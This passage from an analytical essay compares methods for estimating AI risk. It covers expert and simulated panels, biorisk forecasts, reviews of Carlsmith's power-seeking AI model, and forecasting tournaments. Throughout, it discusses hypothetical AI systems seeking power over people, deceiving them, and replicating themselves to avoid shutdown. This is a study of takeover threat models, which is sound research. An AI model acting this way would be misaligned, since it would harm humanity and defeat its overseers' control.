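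Under the original wording, one Opus persona used the intended figure and answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Human panels can lose a correct minority answer in the same way, which is another reason to publish the first-round estimates.

This re-estimate was not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's paper and the personas were adapted from SaferAI's. All the AI models involved date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

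### Two estimates of biological risk

Cybercrime leaves a record of losses, but there are almost no AI-assisted biological attacks to count, so a second, independent estimate of their risk would be especially valuable. Two groups published estimates in 2025 that at first sight appear independent.

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and his colleague John Halstead started from capability tests. According to Murray and colleagues, the pair took a hypothetical test result, such as a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen of a certain complexity with AI's help. They then estimated how much this would increase the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic.

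In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk directly. The institute's summary memo defines that risk as the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At those annual rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3 percent and 14 percent, respectively.

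The two estimates can't be compared directly because they measure different quantities. GovAI's example concerns one kind of attacker, while the institute's question covers any human cause. GovAI's example also starts from what students could do with AI's help. The institute's estimate starts partly from how AI does on a test, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean the AI would help a beginner much. The two results could therefore match by coincidence, or differ even if both were right.

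The two estimates are also not independent, because Righetti worked on both. He may have influenced which capabilities the survey asked about and how it framed the risk, though 46 specialists are unlikely to have deferred to him, and either estimate could still be right. A cleaner comparison would have a team that worked on neither study estimate the risk of the institute's exact event under the same conditions.

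The historical record is too short to show whether 0.3 or 1.5 percent is closer to the true yearly risk. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. Even 50 years without an attack would rule out only a yearly risk above about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and both estimates are well below that.

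### Asking for the parts or the total

The institute's specialists estimated total damage, while SaferAI's experts estimated the parts that its formula combines. There is a serious argument that asking for the total is better, because an expert who estimates yearly damage can allow for more criminals taking up a profitable attack, companies spending more on defence as losses grow, or governments stepping in. SaferAI's formula leaves most of this out, and any of these effects could matter more than an error in estimating one attack step. Breaking up the question can also hide disagreement. Experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have already settled that question by choosing the formula.

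SaferAI responds that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. People who estimate a total may be picturing different attacks, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or understood the question differently. The confusion over ransoms supports this. It arose even with a narrow question, but the narrowness allowed Lorenz and Fritz to find the cause and fix it. If experts had estimated only the total damage, a similar misreading would probably have gone unnoticed.

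A total also doesn't show where to intervene. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expect cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52 percent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The forecast is useful to an insurer, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to spend money on keeping intruders out or on recovering from an attack.

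There is little evidence on which method is more accurate. *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on elicitation, cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions up, but their findings may not apply to a risk like this. The truck arm at the ammonia plant is a counterexample, because the team that divided the accident most finely produced the least believable number. Splitting a question helps when there are data or knowledge about the parts. Otherwise, it replaces one guess with several, and the answer can depend on how many parts someone thought of.

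Ideally, the same panel would estimate both the total loss and the parts of the formula, starting with the total, before the experts have seen the formula. If the total is far from the product of the parts, the organisers can ask what the formula is missing. SaferAI would like to do this but hasn't had the time or the money to pay experts. Until somebody does, the parts are the better guide to where a defence would help, but there is no strong reason to trust their product over a direct estimate of the loss.

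### What agreement can prove

Disagreement between estimates is easier to interpret than agreement. If two teams estimate the same quantity and one answer is R times the other, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true figure is. For the truck arm, R was still about 14,000 after the teams had adopted shared assumptions, so at least one team was off by a factor of about 118 or more.

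Agreement between estimates is evidence that they are right only if they could have gone wrong separately. Suppose two teams, working independently, each have an even chance of getting the right order of magnitude, and otherwise pick one of ten wrong ones at random. Both are right 25 percent of the time, and they agree on the same wrong answer only 2.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1). If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.25 / 0.275, or 91 percent. But if both copied their figure from the same handbook, they would agree every time, and the chance that they are right would still be 50 percent.

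Real cases fall in between, so a reviewer should find out what the two groups shared before giving weight to their agreement. The chemical teams shared some of their handbooks. SaferAI's two panels shared a formula, a baseline and a set of hacking tests, and a flaw in any of these could mislead both. Experts who have argued face to face share whatever the most persuasive person told them.

Only a comparison with known results can show that the estimates are accurate. Lorenz and Fritz made one by asking their simulated panels to predict how well various AI systems had done on three hacking benchmarks, given the scores of the other systems. The GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels did well, with an average error between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The personas' stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one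 score from a list of similar ones is also much easier than predicting how many ransomware gangs there will be, for which the panels had no comparable list.

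## Re-estimates of Carlsmith's power-seeking AI model

About 30 people have put their own numbers into the risk model that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, and another 42 have answered a modified version. The first group's overall estimates range from practically zero to more than 77 percent. Since nearly everyone kept Carlsmith's steps, a reader can see which steps they disagree on.

### Six premises and their product

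*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that seek power over people because something is wrong with the systems' objectives. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over humans, and can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it.

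| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failure | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
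| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip one of the premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. The report still shows the original six probabilities, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

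Carlsmith never claimed much precision. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and assigning low or high probabilities to the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

### Who reviewed it

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder where Carlsmith worked, commissioned reviews of the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews. The reviewers include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and several people who work on AI safety, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027. Two of the reviewers are anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in that format.

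The funder later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Ten of them counted as AI experts. The forecasters answered individually in September 2022, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The final medians date from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Range, public reviews | Range, 21 superforecasters alone | Superforecasters' final median |
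|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 5–92% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 20–100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 5–100% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 10–95% | 0.001–100% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 0–70% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 0.1–100% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 0–15% | 1% |

The table leaves out three answers that don't fit its rows. One anonymous reviewer put the catastrophe premise far below 0.1 percent, possibly after misreading it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave 95 percent for something like alignment difficulty, but without assuming strong incentives. One superforecaster gave an overall figure of "20% or around 0%".

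### Where the estimates diverge

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, against Carlsmith's 5 percent, but they were more worried than he was about the first three premises. Their final medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. Their medians for the other three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, against his 25 percent. So the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what happens after someone builds a dangerous system, particularly whether people would stop it in time.

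The reviewers disagreed about how easy correction would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He thought several competing developers, good cybersecurity and control over computing power would all help. Kokotajlo replied in effect that much of this optimism depends on early, limited disasters that frighten people into acting, and that there are many ways such a warning could fail to come. Soares doubted that governments and companies would react well even if it came. Neel Nanda wanted warnings to be a separate step in the model, which would have made this disagreement visible in the numbers.

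Two reviewers can also reach the same total for different reasons. Wallace and one of the anonymous reviewers both gave 2 percent. Wallace put the chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070 at 10 percent, and the chance of high-impact failure, if the earlier premises held, at 95 percent. The anonymous reviewer gave 90 percent for feasibility and 10 percent for high-impact failure. AI has advanced quickly since then. If a reader now treats feasibility as certain and keeps every other answer, Wallace's estimate rises to 17 percent, while the anonymous reviewer's rises to only 2.5 percent.

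Thorstad gave the lowest complete estimate among the public reviews. His estimates were 400 times lower than Carlsmith's on alignment difficulty and 80 times lower on disempowerment, and these two answers explain most of the gap between their totals. Differences over incentives explain little of the spread among the other reviewers.

Disagreement over the catastrophe premise is partly about values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50 percent because the AI systems that took over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. The superforecasters' median of 40 percent may reflect similar views, or some of them may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle the disagreement about values or the meaning of the term.

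None of these estimates is independent of Carlsmith's, because the reviewers had read his report. Four of the eleven who rated incentives gave his 80 percent, and Aschenbrenner repeated three of Carlsmith's six numbers. Round numbers sometimes match by chance, but collecting the reviewers' estimates before showing them Carlsmith's would have been easy.

### Reviewers who objected to the steps

Soares rejected the decomposition most clearly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate much too low. He replaced the six premises with three and multiplied their probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to get a lower bound of 77 percent. He thought survival required many things to go right, so he considered it backwards to list the conditions for disaster.

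Other reviewers filled in most of the form but disliked it. Lifland thought it gave too little weight to the number of developers who might each cause a disaster. One anonymous reviewer left alignment difficulty blank and complained that the framing ignored links between deliberate misuse and loss of control. The other anonymous reviewer wanted a simpler argument. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without first understanding how to shape their goals, in which case timelines and alignment difficulty are hardly separate questions.

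Levinstein pointed out that people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily. That could happen without a trillion dollars of damage first, so Carlsmith's product of probabilities would leave it out.

### "Dissolving" the risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that the problem was multiplying single numbers. Froolow wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15 percent if such AI were invented.

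Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. Froolow asked them to assume that advanced AI had been invented, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use it to cause. Multiplying the pooled answers to the six remaining questions gave 18.7 percent, close to the fund's figure.

Froolow's simulation then drew one person's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent. The headline figure of 1.6 percent was the geometric mean of the odds, a pooling rule described earlier. When the simulation used only the experts' answers, or adjusted versions of the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35 to 40 percent of the results were below 3 percent.

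A smaller example shows where the low results come from. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Chance of step A | Chance of step B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean is 25 percent, the same as multiplying two average chances of 50 percent, but the median is only 9 percent. Replacing an average step with a low one divides the product by five, while replacing it with a high one multiplies it by only 1.8. Most combinations therefore fall below the mean, and one very high result raises the mean. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6 percent and the median is 0.07 percent.

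### Mean or median

For most decisions the mean is the right figure. An insurer with 100 policies in each row of the table should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 claims from 400 policies, or 25 percent. If it set premiums by the median, it would collect only enough to cover 36 claims.

Several readers made this objection to Froolow's 1.6 percent. About 5 percent of the essay's own simulations had a risk of 50 percent or more, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 points to the overall chance, which is already more than 1.6 percent. The mean of all the simulations was 9.7 percent. The difference mattered for the contest because the fund had said it would treat an estimate below 7 percent as a major change.

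The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose there is an even chance of ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50 percent chance that we are alone, so we should not be surprised to see none. The average is misleading here because the question is how likely the number is to be zero. Carlsmith's question is how likely a catastrophe is, and the mean across the possibilities gives that probability directly.

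Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that the spread was useful. Suppose a house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. If a builder then says that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50 percent chance and all others have a 1 percent chance, the owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. On this view, a funder should spend more on finding out whether AI is a high or a low risk, and should have a plan for each.

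That advice is good when the spread describes different ways the world could be, but Froolow's spread describes differences between people's answers. One respondent might say 50 percent because they think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might say 50 percent because they think alignment is either very easy or almost impossible, and they don't know which. Their survey answers are identical, but research could resolve only the second person's uncertainty.

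Drawing each answer from a different person causes a further problem, because pessimists tend to be pessimistic about several steps. If the two-step example always combined low with low and high with high, the mean would be 41 percent instead of 25. The same effect appears among the nine Carlsmith reviewers who gave a number for all six premises. Averaging each premise across the nine and multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent, while multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging gives 11.2 percent. Froolow acknowledged that the method breaks down when the answers are correlated.

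The headline estimate of 1.6 percent also depended on a few very low answers. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent. Low results still outnumbered high ones, but far fewer were extremely low. I would not use 1.6 percent as an estimate of the risk.

### Changing the structure instead of the inputs

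In 2023 Froolow wrote a second essay that used the same survey answers but combined them differently. Carlsmith's steps contain no dates except the 2070 deadline. Froolow turned them into a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the alignment problem, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic or a permanent world dictatorship. Whichever comes first prevents the others.

The respondents' median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a calculation that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives slightly too late. Suppose a catastrophe would happen in 30 years, and a solution will take 20, 32 or 50 years with equal probability. The median solution date is two years too late, but the solution still has a one in three chance of arriving in time.

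Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew only the dates at random, so that any change would come from the structure. The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. Part of that probability shifted to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster fell by less. Inventing the AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

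The result depends on treating alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which Froolow admitted was probably unrealistic. Other structural changes would raise the estimate. Both of Froolow's essays model a single AI system, but containing one system doesn't prevent a later one from causing a catastrophe. If ten systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

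### A version with sliders

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's risk model. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, compare their result with the reviewers', and choose how much weight each reviewer gets. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong.

One control widens the uncertainty around every premise. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, this lowers the median risk from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly moves. MTAIR's developers pointed out that the effect reverses if survival requires several things to go right. If A and B in the two-step example are steps to survival, the median chance of survival is 9 percent, so the median risk is 91 percent, although the mean risk is 75 percent. Greater uncertainty about the inputs can therefore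 lower or raise the median risk, depending on whether the model lists steps to catastrophe or steps to survival, which is a good reason to distrust the median here.

### Do more steps push the estimate down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls the general worry the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his estimate. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too low a probability. They may avoid very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

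Carlsmith fully accepts the last point and calls his estimate a lower bound for power-seeking catastrophes. On the others, he replies that a short argument can hide necessary conditions, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits this is a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

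Reluctance to give high probabilities can make the final estimate too low, but only by a limited amount. If six steps each have a true probability of 99 percent, their product is 94 percent. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any step would get at most 53 percent. That is a serious error, but it can't explain why Thorstad's and Soares's estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

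Froolow's survey offers a better test because respondents also estimated the total directly. Their pooled direct estimate was 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from the steps. Among the experts, the direct estimate was 39.1 percent, compared with 29.6 percent from the steps. Both gaps are modest and in the direction expected if the objection is right. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but he gave an overall figure of 65 percent, partly out of deference to people more pessimistic than himself.

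Good Judgment explicitly asked the superforecasters about the fallacy. Most of their overall estimates roughly match the product of their answers for the individual steps, but two are far higher. One forecaster gave an overall estimate of 15 percent when the steps multiply to 0.4 percent, and another gave 5 percent when they multiply to 0.007 percent. These two forecasters may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or misunderstood a premise.

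Multiplying the group's medians is no substitute for asking each person for an overall estimate. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the superforecasters' medians for the six premises fell from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, while the median of their overall estimates rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. Someone who saw only the medians for the premises would have concluded that the group had become less worried.

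## Structured debate between forecasters who disagree

Carlsmith's reviewers wrote separately, so a reader can see which premises they disagree on but not whether arguing with one another would have changed their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on the question together. They must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their estimates. A neutral moderator often enforces the rules. In slides published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the psychologist Cory Clark argues that science needs adversarial collaboration because researchers' existing beliefs affect how they judge evidence, and some researchers adjust their methods to favour the conclusion they prefer.

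The Forecasting Research Institute has tried structured debate on AI risk twice, first in a large tournament and then with a small group who argued for eight weeks. Neither brought the two sides much closer to agreement, but the second showed a good deal about why they disagree so strongly.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

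These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | AI catastrophe | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was widest for AI, and months of discussion hardly narrowed it. Some readers blamed the format. They suspected that many superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, that few of the experts knew much about machine learning, and that participants lost interest over time. The institute designed its second study partly to test these explanations.

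### Calculating the value of a crux

The second study also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The most useful cruxes are those whose answers would bring the two sides closer together.

Suppose one analyst sees a 20 percent chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost companies over $1 billion a year by 2035, and another sees a 2 percent chance. They consider a possible crux of their disagreement, which is whether a test will show, by 2028, an AI system carrying out a whole attack, from break-in to payment, without human help. Each analyst says how likely that is and what their fraud forecast would be once the result is known.

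| | First analyst | Second analyst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test shows this | 50% | 5% | |
| Chance of the $1 billion loss, today | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| The same, if a test shows it | 35% | 21% | 14 points |
| The same, if no test does | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

To average the last two gaps, the analysts need a single probability for the test result. The institute's method takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 19 percent. The expected gap is 0.19 × 14 + 0.81 × 4, or about 6 points, so learning the test result should remove two thirds of the disagreement.

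It can do this only because the analysts expect different test results. Each analyst's current estimate is the average of their estimates under the two results, weighted by how likely they think each result is (for the first analyst, half of 35 plus half of 5). If they agreed on how likely each result was, the expected gap would still be 18 points, as long as the first analyst remained more worried under either result.

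A second measure, the value of information, shows how far the answer should move one person. If C is the crux and U is the outcome in dispute, it is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10. For the first analyst, D is 0.026 if a test shows a complete attack and 0.041 if none does, which averages 0.034. Finding out for certain whether the $1 billion loss will happen would be worth 0.217, so this crux provides about 15 percent of the most that any question could.

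### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a debate the institute held among 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

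Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

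The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed theirs only to correct a typing error.

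A few people changed their minds because of the exercise. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent, partly because the discussions made it seem more likely that AI could take over without humans dying out soon afterwards. One sceptic estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that they would change their forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their current forecast was probably too low and multiplied it by ten.

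Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could list the other's best arguments in a survey at the end. But the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and the match wasn't complete. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises.

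### The best cruxes they found

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent.

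To show how much it would help, Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair of participants with the median result among all 121 possible pairs. They call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| The same, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
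| The same, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The study's logarithmic measure of disagreement is expected to fall by 5.35 percent, and the gap in percentage points from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The study gives 21.48, apparently because it applied the 5.35 percent to the gap in points.) If testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael end up further apart. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which testers find nothing alarming and Yael worries less.

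The best question from eight weeks of searching should still leave about 95 percent of a typical pair's disagreement in place. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever putting it above 1 percent. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of. Answers to several questions together might resolve more of the disagreement than any single answer, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

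Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1 percent if the typical superforecaster from the tournament put the risk at 5 percent or more. The median concerned participant would drop to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't move, so the answer to that question should widen the gap. Participants probably expected to be persuaded by whatever persuaded people who reason as they do, rather than simply to copy their peers.

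Some popular topics were nearly irrelevant. The median member of each group would be no more or less worried about catastrophe if American economic growth averaged 4 percent until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if world output grew by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten would become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how dangerous AI had become.

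The conditional forecasts are fragile, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact ranking of cruxes. One question was about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After the group spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17 percent, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

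### Disagreement about when

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and typical well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
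| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100.)

Both groups also gave high probabilities, 88 and 90 percent, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

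A figure such as 0.12 percent covers only one kind of outcome before one date, and several of the forecasters who gave it still called the risk too high. Any risk model with a cut-off date, including Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070, will make people who expect the danger later look unconcerned.

The forecasters still agree less than the last row of the table suggests, partly because the broader question also counts outcomes short of extinction. The medians for whether AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100 were 12 percent and about 0.02 percent. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, since most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years.

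The disagreement over dates rested on differences that had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that something would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Because many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent. One concerned participant observed that sceptics tend to multiply the steps needed for extinction, while concerned people tend to multiply the steps needed for survival.

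Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested the simpler explanation that anyone predicting a break with the past has to argue for it, while the other side can point to the historical record. Because the groups argued only about AI, the study can't show whether this trust reflects a general habit of mind or the demands of this one debate.

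### What has happened since

The debate showed where each group's number came from, but only events can show which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the superforecasters were further off. They had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

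These results count against the sceptics' argument that AI will take longer to arrive than enthusiasts expect. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century. Their low estimates also depended on AI having no reason to kill everyone, on the difficulty of doing so, and on people reacting in time, none of which the benchmark scores test.

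At least one of the 33 quick questions from 2023 now looks settled. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a listed problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several computer checkers. For the question to resolve yes, a panel must also agree that AI supplied the key pieces. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so a yes seems likely.

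The sceptics had given the proof a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so on this question the sceptics expected more of AI. Both groups had also said that the proof would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent after such a proof and the median concerned participant at 20 percent, close to where each group finished the study. A participant who now says the proof justifies a large change in their estimate would have to explain why they didn't think so in 2023. This makes advance forecasts worth collecting even when they don't bring anyone's views closer together.

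There is no public evidence yet on whether the 22 participants have updated as they said they would. The only hint, from the study itself, is discouraging. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of the political response to AI. The study's journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), replaces "potential and pitfalls" in the original report's subtitle with the more pessimistic "limits".

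The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, could provide better evidence because it surveys the same experts and superforecasters repeatedly and can show whether they change their estimates when a question resolves. But panel members don't have to defend their estimates to an opponent, so the survey is less likely to uncover a difference like the one between 2045 and 2450.

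### Devil's advocates and real opponents

A small team may not be able to recruit 11 people who think its risk model is wrong. It can more easily appoint a colleague as devil's advocate to argue against the estimate, but Artner and colleagues noted in their review of intelligence techniques that doing so can leave people more confident in their original view. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more and better ideas when someone in the group really disagreed with them than when that person was playing devil's advocate. These were short laboratory discussions, so they are only indirect evidence about risk estimates.

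A devil's advocate is poorly suited to finding cruxes. Finding them requires forecasters to say honestly how their estimates would change if a particular event happened, and someone playing a role has no estimate of their own to change. A devil's advocate can still do work that doesn't depend on belief, such as listing attack routes that the risk model leaves out. To test the equations or the main parameters, a team would do better to find someone who has already published a different answer.

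The team may also find real disagreement within its own expert panel. SaferAI's experts, for instance, disagreed about whether AI would bring many more people into ransomware. SaferAI could ask each side how many ransomware gangs it expects and what it would conclude from each possible result, then use gang counts over the next few years to judge which side to listen to.

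## Outside review of AI developers' risk reports

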